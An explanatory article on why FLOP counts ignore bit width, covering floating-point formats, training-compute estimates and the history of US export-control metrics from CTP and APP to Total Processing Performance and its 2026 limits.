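# Why FLOP counts mismeasure computational work: bit-width scaling and runtime data

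## What does a FLOP count measure?

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, usually an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, which are written in a binary version of scientific notation. It is the usual unit of computational work. Chip makers advertise how many FLOP a chip can perform per second, AI researchers report how many FLOP a training run took, and governments have written both kinds of figures into law. However, the unit has no fixed size. Computers store floating-point numbers in anywhere from 4 to 64 bits (binary digits), and an operation counts as one FLOP regardless of how many bits its numbers have.

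Multiplying two matrices, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes about two billion FLOP whether the program uses FP64, a format that gives every number 64 bits, or FP4, which gives it four. But the two computations differ in memory, circuitry, precision and speed. The two input matrices fill 16 megabytes in FP64 and one megabyte in FP4. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) points out that a 64-bit operation needs many more transistors than an 8-bit one, and so more chip area and energy. FP64 can represent about 18 billion billion different numbers, while FP4 can represent 15, so a single FP4 multiplication has 37 possible products. NVIDIA lists a peak speed for its Rubin processor of 33 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 35,000 trillion in its version of FP4. At those rates, the matrix product would take about 61 microseconds in FP64 and less than a tenth of a microsecond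 in FP4.

### Counting the operations in a matrix product

The figure of two billion comes from a short calculation. The numerical analyst Nicholas Higham defines a flop as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, and by convention a square root also counts as one. Each entry in the product of two n-by-n matrices combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second, which takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions. The product has n² entries, so the whole job takes

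n² × (2n − 1) = 2n³ − n² operations.

For n = 2, if the first matrix has the top row (1, 2) and the second has the left column (5, 7), the top-left entry of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, which takes two multiplications and one addition. The product has four such entries, so computing it takes 12 operations, while 2n³ gives 16. The relative gap shrinks as matrices grow. At n = 1,000, the exact count is 1.999 billion and 2n³ gives 2 billion, so practitioners drop the smaller n² term.

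Hardware usually performs the multiplication and addition together as a multiply-accumulate, which computes D = A × B + C, where C is the running total. If every total starts at zero, multiplying two n × n matrices takes exactly n³ multiply-accumulates, and counting each as two operations gives 2n³.

That factor of two is a convention, and Higham traces how it changed. In the 1981 guide to MATLAB, the software's creator, Cleve Moler, defined one flop as a multiplication and an addition, together with the associated indexing and storage. In 1989 the second edition of Golub and Van Loan's textbook *Matrix Computations* redefined the flop as a single arithmetic operation, which doubled the count for most matrix algorithms even though computers did the same work. Both conventions survive in software. When Marius Hobbhahn measured AI workloads for the research group Epoch AI, three of his counting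 tools counted a fused multiply-add as one operation and the profilers counted it as two, so he had to halve the profilers' figures to compare them. Chip makers also count it as two. A contributor to *A100*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, explained that the A100 chip's advertised 312 trillion operations per second are 156 trillion multiplications and 156 trillion additions.

Legal definitions can be looser. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, copying a number into memory would count. This matters little in practice. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, matrix multiplication makes up so much of the computation in AI training that an estimate can leave out the other operations. The definition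 also does not specify the bit width of the numbers.

### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number has three parts. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits gives an exponent, and the remaining bits give a fraction (also called the mantissa). For most values the number is

± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − bias),

where the bias is a constant that lets the stored exponent stand for negative powers as well as positive ones. FP4 is small enough to decode by hand. It has one sign bit, two exponent bits, one fraction bit and a bias of 1. The pattern 0 11 1 has a positive sign, an exponent of 3 − 1 = 2 and a fraction of one half, so it stands for 1.5 × 2² = 6, the largest number in the format. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists the full set: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with their negatives.

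More exponent bits widen the range of magnitudes, and more fraction (mantissa) bits put the representable numbers closer together. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32, which gives it nearly the same range as FP32 but leaves it fewer fraction bits than FP16. FP8 has two common variants, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent (E) and mantissa (M) bits.

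| Format | Bits (sign + exponent + fraction) | Distinct finite values | π after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 (1 + 11 + 52) | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.141592653589793 |
| FP32 | 32 (1 + 8 + 23) | about 4.3 × 10⁹ | 3.1415927 |
| FP16 | 16 (1 + 5 + 10) | 63,487 | 3.140625 |
| BF16 | 16 (1 + 8 + 7) | 65,279 | 3.140625 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 (1 + 4 + 3) | 253 | 3.25 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 (1 + 5 + 2) | 247 | 3 |
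| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 (1 + 2 + 1) | 15 | 3 |

The counts are slightly lower than the number of bit patterns because zero has two patterns, one for each sign, and most formats reserve some patterns for infinity or for "not a number", the result of an invalid operation.

*UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2026) explains that FP4's narrow range makes it hard to train a model with. NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of the format, therefore groups numbers into blocks of 16 and multiplies the numbers in each block by a shared 8-bit scale factor. A further 32-bit factor rescales the whole matrix.

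The precision label on a matrix operation describes only the inputs. In an FP4 matrix multiplication, NVIDIA's circuits read 4-bit numbers but add up the products at higher precision and deliver the result in FP32.

### Peak rate, achieved rate and total operations

People use the word "flops" for three different quantities. The peak rate is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) that a chip would perform if its arithmetic circuits never waited for data. The achieved rate is the number per second it performs on a real program. The total, measured in FLOP rather than FLOP/s, is the number of operations a job takes from start to finish.

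A chip's peak rate depends on the number format. The Joint Research Centre's rule of thumb is that each halving of precision doubles the rate, and many chips follow it. But Rubin's peak more than quadruples from 4,000 trillion operations per second in FP16 to 17,500 trillion in FP8, then doubles to 35,000 trillion in NVFP4.

That last figure is a dense rate, meaning that the chip processes every element of the matrices. Manufacturers also quote a sparse rate. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring elements are zero. Hawkins and Vuduc note that some vendors count the skipped operations anyway, which can double the advertised speed. The hardware specialist Glenn Lockwood lists NVIDIA's GB300 at 2,500 trillion dense operations per second in FP16 and 5,000 trillion sparse. Rubin's headline figure of 50,000 trillion is a sparse rate, as Tom's Hardware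 reported in *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. By contrast, the supercomputing benchmark High Performance Conjugate Gradient, which tests machines on matrices made up mostly of zeros, counts only operations on the non-zero elements.

No program sustains the peak rate for long, because circuits sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the ratio of the achieved rate to the peak rate. Hobbhahn measured it for 13 image-recognition networks on the P100, a much older NVIDIA chip, and most fell between 0.3 and 0.75. Two were below 0.04, which he attributed to a counting error in the profiler.

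Utilisation links the chip's speed to the size of a training run. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives the formula

C = N × L × H × U,

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip and U the utilisation. One of its worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

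The Commission also accepts an estimate that starts from the model. For a large language model of the common "transformer" design it is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the multiply-accumulate. Each parameter takes part in about one multiply-accumulate per token when the model makes a prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, a ratio that Hobbhahn's measurements support. The Joint Research Centre compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

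The guidelines tell providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", and the second formula has no term for precision. Precision still affects the first formula through H, because a chip's peak rate is higher in a narrower format. If the developer in the H100 example had used an 8-bit format with twice the peak rate at the same utilisation, the formula would have given about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same chips running for the same 370,000 hours.

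A single FLOP total can combine operations of different bit widths. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and trained an FP8 version for comparison. The 6PD formula, which is only approximate here because the model is not a pure transformer, gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for each. In the NVFP4 run, NVIDIA kept 16% of the model's linear layers (its main matrix multiplications) in BF16 and left other parts in BF16 or FP32, so even that run's total counts operations of several widths equally.

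Export controls on chips use the peak rate, which a regulator can read off a specification without running a program. Laws about AI models use the total. The EU presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Neither kind of rule limits the achieved rate, but estimating a total from chip-hours requires it.

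Totals and rates are easy to confuse because "FLOP" can mean either an operation or an operation per second. Higham found that the Oxford English Dictionary gives the second definition and the Chambers Dictionary the first. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) confuses a total with a rate when it describes training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second". *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* gives the compute needed to train a leading model as "tens to hundreds of yottaflops", which looks like a rate but must mean a total of roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations.

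### Why the count worked for scientific computing

Hawkins and Vuduc write that for about 40 years, people could mostly assume a flop meant an FP64 addition or multiplication. Large computers typically ran jobs such as physical simulation, which Kepner (2026) uses as his example of 64-bit work in *Accelerated Computing Data Foundations*. If each operation took the same amount of work, a program with twice the FLOP involved twice the arithmetic. While everyone used one width, leaving it out didn't distort such comparisons, because any weight for width would have cancelled out.

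Even then the count was only a proxy. Higham warns that it ignores the time spent moving data, which on modern machines can equal or exceed the time spent on arithmetic. He still considers it useful for choosing between algorithms when most of their operations are of a similar kind.

Current chips do not meet that condition. Lockwood's figures for NVIDIA's B200 and its successor, the B300, show peak FP64 performance falling from 37 trillion operations per second to 1.2 trillion, while dense FP4 performance rises from 9,000 trillion to 14,000 trillion. The B300 is therefore about 30 times slower in FP64 and about one and a half times faster in FP4. For Rubin, NVIDIA quotes 200 trillion FP64 operations per second in matrix multiplication, a rate the chip reaches by making several passes over lower-precision circuits. Each FP64 operation in that count therefore represents several lower-precision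 operations in the hardware.

The Joint Research Centre treats number formats as irrelevant to the 6PD formula, except for BitNet, a design that replaces ordinary multiplications with 1-bit arithmetic. It suggests that the coefficient for such models might fall from 6 to as little as 0.16, which it gets by dividing 6 by the ratio of the energy the two kinds of arithmetic use. The result is no longer a count of operations, because it weights each operation by the energy it uses.

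The US government weights operations by bit width when it measures chips, using a metric called Total Processing Performance (TPP) that multiplies the peak rate by the bit width. The European Commission's guidelines rule out this weighting for models. A measure of computing could also depend on the data. Multiplying by a number already known to be zero always gives zero, so Hawkins and Vuduc would not count this as work. They propose to measure work using entropy, the average uncertainty about which value a variable takes. Under their measure, two operations of the same width can represent different amounts of work.

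## How did export rules weight word length before 2022?

US export rules adjusted for bit width, under the name "word length", decades before the government introduced TPP in 2022. In the 1980s the rules limited computers by their Processing Data Rate. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, called this "essentially a bit processing rate". An exporter took a weighted average of the number of bits in an instruction and the number in an operand, and divided it by the time the instruction took. The operand had to be the shortest one the machine supported, so being especially fast on 64-bit numbers did not raise a computer's rate. The minimum operand length was 16 bits for fixed-point numbers (mostly integers) and 30 bits for floating-point numbers. Lawrence objected that short operands were not the most important ones in much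 scientific work, and thought the highest rate over all operand lengths would be a better guide.

The next metric, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), did use the highest rating over all word lengths. Exporters rated computers by CTP from August 1991 to April 2006, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

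### Composite Theoretical Performance

The unit of CTP was a million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter worked out how many operations per second each arithmetic unit could perform, multiplied that rate by a factor for word length, and then combined the units into a single number. The word-length step was

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96.

R is the unit's rate in millions of operations per second, WL is the number of bits in an operand, and TP is the unit's theoretical performance. The formula is the same in the 2001 version of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the regulations, and in the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) rule that replaced CTP for computers.

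An operation's weight was one third plus an amount proportional to its number of bits, with a 64-bit operation weighted at 1. Shorter operations therefore had more weight than a strictly proportional rule would give them.

| Word length (bits) | CTP weight | Proportional weight (WL/64) | CTP rating if speed doubles with each halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
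| 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.417 | 0.125 | 3.33 |

The last column describes a floating-point unit that can perform one 64-bit, two 32-bit, four 16-bit or eight 8-bit operations in the same time. Proportional weights would give it a rating of 1 at every width. Under CTP, its rating rose as the words got shorter, and the exporter had to use the highest rating. The CTP weight is a linear function of word length that starts at one third instead of zero, although Hawkins and Vuduc describe the scaling as non-linear.

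The calculation counted fixed-point additions at a third of their rate, so a unit that performed eight 8-bit integer additions at a time would rate 1.11 instead of 3.33. For specialised logic processors that used none of the listed arithmetic or logic operations, the regulation did apply a weight strictly proportional to word length, WL/64. It also excluded unusually short execution times for operations on predetermined values, such as multiplication by 0 or 1, so ratings did not reflect shortcuts that depended on the data.

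The final step discounted parallel hardware. When several units shared a memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75%. For units without a shared memory, the credit fell as their number grew, down to 30% for each unit after the 256th, and slow connections could reduce it further. Even with fast connections, 1,024 identical units counted as about 360. Under the earlier Processing Data Rate, processors without a shared memory had counted as separate machines, which led to odd results. In an example from Lawrence, the rules for China would have allowed a licence for a machine with 16 linked processors but not for one with two of the same processors sharing a large memory.

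AMD's Opteron, a server processor that the Bureau of Industry and Security used as an example in its guide, shows how the calculation worked. At 2.6 GHz it ran through 2,600 million clock cycles per second, and each of its cores could perform one 64-bit multiplication and one 64-bit addition per cycle. CTP treated these as two units, each with R = 2,600 and L = 1. Counting only this 64-bit arithmetic, the rating of one core was

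2,600 + 0.75 × 2,600 = 4,550 MTOPS.

Now suppose that the core also had fast instructions for short words. If each floating-point unit could perform two 32-bit operations per cycle, it would rate 5,200 × 2/3, or about 3,467 MTOPS. A separate integer unit that could perform eight 8-bit additions per cycle would rate 20,800 × 1/3 × 5/12, or about 2,889 MTOPS. If all three could run at once, the total would be

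3,467 + 0.75 × 3,467 + 0.75 × 2,889 ≈ 8,230 MTOPS.

The core would be no faster on 64-bit numbers, but its rating would be about 80% higher.

### Why the Commerce Department abandoned CTP

By 2006 this was a practical problem. Chip makers had added multimedia instructions, which process several short numbers at once, to cheap mass-market processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that counting these operations overstated computers' scientific capability by up to a factor of two. As a result, CTP rated clusters of ordinary processors too high relative to vector supercomputers, which are specialised to apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. The Bureau considered these specialised machines much more important for national security.

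Ordinary chips had also kept overtaking the control limits. The government raised its limit for most exports from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS in January 1996, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. A later review on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website forecast that companies would sell single chips above 2,000 MTOPS by late 1999 or early 2000. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* recounts how the limits briefly kept an Apple desktop computer out of some countries in 1999. By 2001 the main limit was 6,500 MTOPS, and in December 2003 it rose from 28,000 to 190,000, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records. A later desktop chip, the Pentium G4560, would have exceeded even that limit, since Intel rated it at 190,750 MTOPS in a 2020 list for customers in countries that still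 required CTP.

CTP was also hard to calculate. Exporters sometimes needed confidential details of a computer's design, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that even with those details, experts had trouble agreeing on the correct value. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* reports that the computer industry thought MTOPS no longer reflected the technology, and that some critics wanted a measure in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second).

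The simplest alternative to CTP was to count a computer's processors. More elaborate proposals would have addressed a weakness of peak rates by adding memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between processor and memory, or interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it moves between processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected all the alternatives because they raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data than CTP.

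The Bureau also wanted a single number that the government could audit and that did not depend on software. This ruled out measured performance, because better software could double the speed of an application on the same machine. In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a metric that exporters could usually calculate from published specifications. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, accepted it unanimously.

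### Adjusted Peak Performance

The new metric, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), uses only operations on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. For a computer with n processors, the formula is

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ.

R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications, in trillions per second. It is zero for a processor that cannot perform 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT).

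The two weights in APP are, in effect, assumptions about how much of its peak speed each type of machine could use. The Bureau of Industry and Security based the 0.9 on the share of peak performance that vector systems reached in applications of interest. The 0.3 was a rough estimate of how other systems compared. To count as a vector processor, a chip needs at least two vector units and eight vector registers (small, fast stores), each able to hold at least 64 numbers of 64 bits. The multimedia extensions in ordinary processors fell well short of this.

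For one core of the 2.6 GHz Opteron, which performs two 64-bit operations per cycle, the calculation is

0.3 × 2.6 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.00156 WT.

The division by 1,000 converts billions of operations into trillions. Fast instructions for shorter words make no difference to the result.

The 2006 rule required a licence for many exports of computers above 0.75 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 Opteron processors rated about 1.6 WT. A computer needed 481 Opterons to exceed the threshold, but only 47 of the vector processors in Cray's X1E, which rated about 0.016 WT each. Sun's Fire T2000 server had eight cores for integer work that shared one floating-point unit, and the whole machine rated 0.00011 WT, a fourteenth of a single Opteron core.

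APP also depended on the type of network. The XT3's processors counted together because Cray had designed a special network for them. A cluster of four-processor Opteron servers connected by Ethernet had an APP of 0.00624 WT, the value for a single server, however many servers it contained.

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose 0.75 WT after considering which computers the Defense and Energy Departments bought and used, and which ones other countries could obtain. China already had clusters of commodity processors on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. The Bureau expected the change to cut licence applications for high-performance computers by about 90% over six months, or six applications.

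The Bureau initially kept CTP in US rules for some controls on microprocessors and related technology, and Intel dates the introduction of a gigaflops measure for processors to November 2007. APP is still in use for computers. AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server processors, and Intel updated its export figures in September 2026.

### How the choice of application set the weight

Under CTP, a 32-bit floating-point operation had two thirds of the weight of a 64-bit one. When APP replaced CTP in April 2006, the weight of a 32-bit operation fell to zero, although the circuits that performed it had not changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that 64-bit performance was the most meaningful measure for export control. It wanted to keep controls on the kind of machines that the Defense and Energy Departments used for advanced research and simulation, including the Energy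 Department's simulations of nuclear weapons. The new weighting reflected an operation's value for such work rather than the number of bits the hardware processed.

The Bureau also had to consider which machines it could control. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* gives three conditions for an effective policy: important security problems must require powerful computers, countries of concern must be able to pursue those problems, and the computers must have features that make them controllable. Short-word arithmetic failed the last condition in 2006 because cheap, widely available processors could do it. A 64-bit metric with extra weight for vector machines singled out expensive, specialised systems that few companies made.

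This reasoning does not suit AI chips, because their most valuable arithmetic uses short formats. With the 0.3 weight for non-vector processors, Lockwood's FP64 figures give NVIDIA's B200 an APP of 11.1 WT and the newer B300 only 0.36 WT. A single B300 would be below even the 2006 control level, although it is faster than the B200 in FP4. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic would have an APP of zero, regardless of its speed in FP4 or FP8.

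The older formula, CTP, would have ranked the two chips differently. Its weight, if extended to 4 bits, would be 0.375. Before any discount for parallel units, the B200's FP4 rate would count as 3,375 trillion operations per second and the B300's as 5,250 trillion. CTP would reflect the B300's gain in AI performance, but it would give FP4 six times the weight that a proportional rule would. Rubin's APP would be about 10 WT or 60 WT, depending on which of NVIDIA's two FP64 rates the exporter used.

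Changing the weight for word length would not fix APP's other gaps. APP leaves out memory bandwidth, so two chips with equal peak rates get the same value even if one spends much more time waiting for data. The Bureau of Industry and Security also listed InfiniBand and Ethernet among the standard networks that do not require adding the servers' APP together. A developer could therefore train a model on thousands of servers connected that way while the cluster's APP stayed at that of its fastest server.

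## How is Total Processing Performance calculated?

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and began weighting operations by bit width again. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added these chips to its list of controlled goods as entry 3A090. The entry covered a chip if the bit width of its operations multiplied by its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) came to 4,800 or more. To be covered, a chip also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting its working memory. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations or 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second.

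This weight was proportional to width, so an 8-bit operation counted one eighth as much as a 64-bit one. Under CTP it counted about 42% as much, and under APP it didn't count at all. Unlike CTP, the rule gave integer operations the same weight as floating-point operations of the same width.

### Complaints about the word "operations"

The 2022 rule did not clearly define an operation. Its notes listed integer, floating-point and fixed-point operations, and added "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations". When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the rule a year later, it summarized the comments it had received. One commenter objected that the rule left "operations" undefined and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Another thought that bit manipulation might include any data processing, and asked how to classify a component for a network router.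 The Bureau replied that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment. A third commenter asked about programmable chips, which have no built-in capacity for calculation, and suggested a practical manual.

The 2022 notes gave a counting rule for "primitive computational units" that do not execute ordinary machine instructions, such as artificial neurons built in circuitry. A unit with N inputs performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated its output. The examples included multiply-accumulate units, for which the rule did not match industry practice. A multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, has three inputs, so the rule, read literally, gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 operations, while the usual count in datasheets is two. For analogue units, the rule multiplied the operation rate by 8 in place of a bit width.

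The rule also left the bit width ambiguous. It used the highest bit length of any input or output, but AI chips often add up products in a wider format than the one they multiply in. If a chip multiplies 8-bit numbers and delivers 32-bit results, and each operation counts as 32 bits wide, the chip reaches 4,800 at only 150 trillion operations per second. The rule's example gave 600 trillion for 8-bit operations, which is correct only if the outputs are no wider than the inputs.

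The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practitioner's guide, as it had done for APP in 2006, but after consulting a technical advisory committee, it decided to simplify the text instead.

### The 2023 formula

The revised entry took effect on 17 November 2023 and introduced the name Total Processing Performance. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

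added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The 2 follows the datasheet convention for multiply-accumulates, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure that the manufacturer advertises. Bit manipulation and other kinds of operation no longer count.

For NVIDIA's A100, which can perform 156 trillion FP16 multiply-accumulates per second, TPP is

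2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992,

which is 4% above the 4,800 limit.

The technical notes to entry 3A090 settle several further points.

The bit length used in TPP is "the largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation". In D = A × B + C, only A and B are inputs to the multiplication, so the running total C and the result D can be wider without affecting TPP. An FP16 multiplication with an FP32 total therefore counts as 16 bits, while the 2022 wording could have made it 32 and doubled the chip's score. If the two inputs have different widths, the wider one counts, so multiplying a 4-bit number by a 16-bit number is a 16-bit operation. The notes do not mention shared scale factors like the one in NVFP4, which adds 8 bits to each block of 16 numbers. The natural reading is 4 bits, the width of the individual numbers, although the format stores an average of at least 4.5 bits per number.

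If a chip supports several bit-widths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP. NVIDIA's Rubin has a TPP of 140,000, which results from both its FP8 rate of 17,500 trillion operations per second and its NVFP4 rate of 35,000 trillion. Its FP16 rate of 4,000 trillion would give only 64,000.

If a chip can process both dense and sparse matrices, only the dense rate counts toward its TPP. Counting Rubin's headline sparse rate of 50,000 trillion operations per second would have raised its TPP to 200,000.

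Under the rule, MacTOPS is the highest rate theoretically possible, which is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. Running more slowly in practice does not lower a chip's TPP.

**Several processing units.** Each unit on the chip counts in full, without CTP's discount for parallel units.

APP remained in use alongside TPP. When a commenter asked which limit would apply to a computer that could be subject to both, the Bureau explained that the APP limit applies to the combined performance of several chips and the TPP limit to a single chip. The Bureau also added a separate line to the computer entry for machines that meet the TPP criteria.

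### Worked examples: the H200 and the MI325X

NVIDIA advertises the H200, a data-centre chip, at 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second with sparsity. The calculation takes three steps:

1. The dense rate is half the sparse one, or 989.5 trillion operations per second.
2. MacTOPS is half the dense rate, or 494.75.
3. TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

The H200's FP8 rate is twice as high and its operands are half as wide, so FP8 gives the same result.

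AMD's competing MI325X has a dense FP16 rate of about 1,300 trillion operations per second, or 650 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore about

2 × 650 × 16 = 20,800.

AMD's more precise figure of 1,307.4 trillion FP16 operations per second gives a Total Processing Performance of 20,918. The difference is small, but one of the limits introduced in 2026 is 21,000, which a chip reaches at 1,312.5 trillion operations per second.

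| Chip | Format used | Dense rate (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FP16 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| H200 | FP16 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| MI325X | FP16 | about 1,300 | 16 | about 20,800 |
| B200 | FP4 | 9,000 | 4 | 36,000 |
| B300 | FP4 | 14,000 | 4 | 56,000 |
| Rubin | FP4 | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 |

TPP ranks the B300 above the B200, the reverse of their order under APP.

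Every figure in the table is a maximum based on a specification. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832 whether it is training a model at half its peak speed or switched off. The formula has no term for utilisation, memory speed or the values the chip processes, so a matrix of zeros counts the same as a matrix of random numbers. As with APP, leaving these factors out keeps the calculation simple and easy to audit.

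A regulator still has to trust the specification. This is a problem for foundries, which manufacture chips designed by other companies, because a customer could understate its chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the most restricted category of entry 3A090. A datasheet or other statement of the chip's TPP can overcome the presumption only if it comes from a designer the government has approved or authorised. Alternatively, a foundry that packages the chip itself outside China can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can estimate that number from the chip's area and manufacturing process, without relying on the designer's figures.

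### Performance density and the limits for a single chip

Under the 2022 rule, a chip with a very high arithmetic rate could avoid entry 3A090 if it exchanged data with other chips at less than 600 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security later learned that some chips outside the controls were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. The 2023 version of the entry has no transfer-rate condition, although the Bureau told one commenter that it had kept the condition. A transfer-rate condition remains in a lower-level entry, 3A991, which covers chips that exchange at least 150 gigabytes per second or perform at least 8 trillion operations per second. The operations limit is not weighted by bit width, so the regulations count operations both with and without that correction.

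Removing the transfer-rate condition left another workaround. A buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were each below 4,800. To prevent this, the Bureau added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area.

The formula uses the area, in square millimetres, of the die, which is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. It counts only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which have a three-dimensional structure and are used in advanced manufacturing processes. Cutting a large chip into smaller ones reduces the TPP of each piece but leaves its density the same.

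Data-centre chips fall into the following categories based on both measures. The labels "a" and "b" refer to paragraphs of entry 3A090, and "a" is the more restricted of the two.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | not covered | not covered | b | a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | not covered | b | b | a |
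| 4,800 or more | a | a | a | a |

A chip with a TPP of 6,000 and a die area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 7.5. If the designer divided it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,000 and the same density, so each would still be in category a. Dividing it into four would reduce each chip's TPP to 1,500, and the entry would not cover them. The density test therefore limits this workaround but does not eliminate it. The buyer would need four times as many chips and would have to connect them.

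A designer could also reduce density by spreading the same performance over more silicon. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 leaves category a if its area exceeds 338 square millimetres, and leaves the entry altogether if it exceeds 625. For a TPP of 4,000, the thresholds are 676 and 2,500 square millimetres. Each unit of performance then requires more silicon, which may discourage the approach.

Under the 2023 rule, exporting data-centre chips in category a to China and many other countries required a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would by default refuse applications for China. For category b, an exporter could instead notify the Bureau and wait up to 25 days for an answer. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) required this notification to include the chip's TPP, its performance density and a datasheet or similar document showing how the company markets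 it.

Marketing affects which rules apply because the entry exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that companies neither design nor market for data centres. A gaming graphics card and a data-centre chip could therefore have the same TPP and density but face different rules.

### The January 2026 limits

In January 2026 the US government relaxed its export policy for some chips with a TPP well above 4,800. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials no longer presume they will refuse an application to export a chip from the United States to China or Macau if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They review these applications case by case instead. The rule lists the H200 and the MI325X as qualifying examples. Exporters still need a licence for both chips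 because their TPPs are more than three and four times the 4,800 limit, respectively.

TPP, like APP, does not measure memory bandwidth, which the rule limits separately. If two chips have the same TPP, the one with faster memory may now face a stricter policy. A chip has to be below both limits, so it cannot offset fast memory with slow arithmetic.

The rule also relies less on the manufacturer's own claims. Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must confirm the chip's specifications, including its TPP, which it can do by testing a sample from each batch. Exporters must report the chip's power consumption at maximum TPP and explain any changes to its specifications since launch. Other conditions are unrelated to chip speed. For example, a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the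 United States.

### The November 2026 limit on remote access

A company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in a data centre abroad. The Bureau addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

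Aggregate TPP extends the metric from one chip to many. An August 2026 version of the regulations, reproduced on the US trade regulation website CustomsMobile, told licence applicants to add up the TPP of each chip. By that method, the new limit is equivalent to about 758 H200s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several whose networks let them share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. APP does not add up servers on standard networks in this way.

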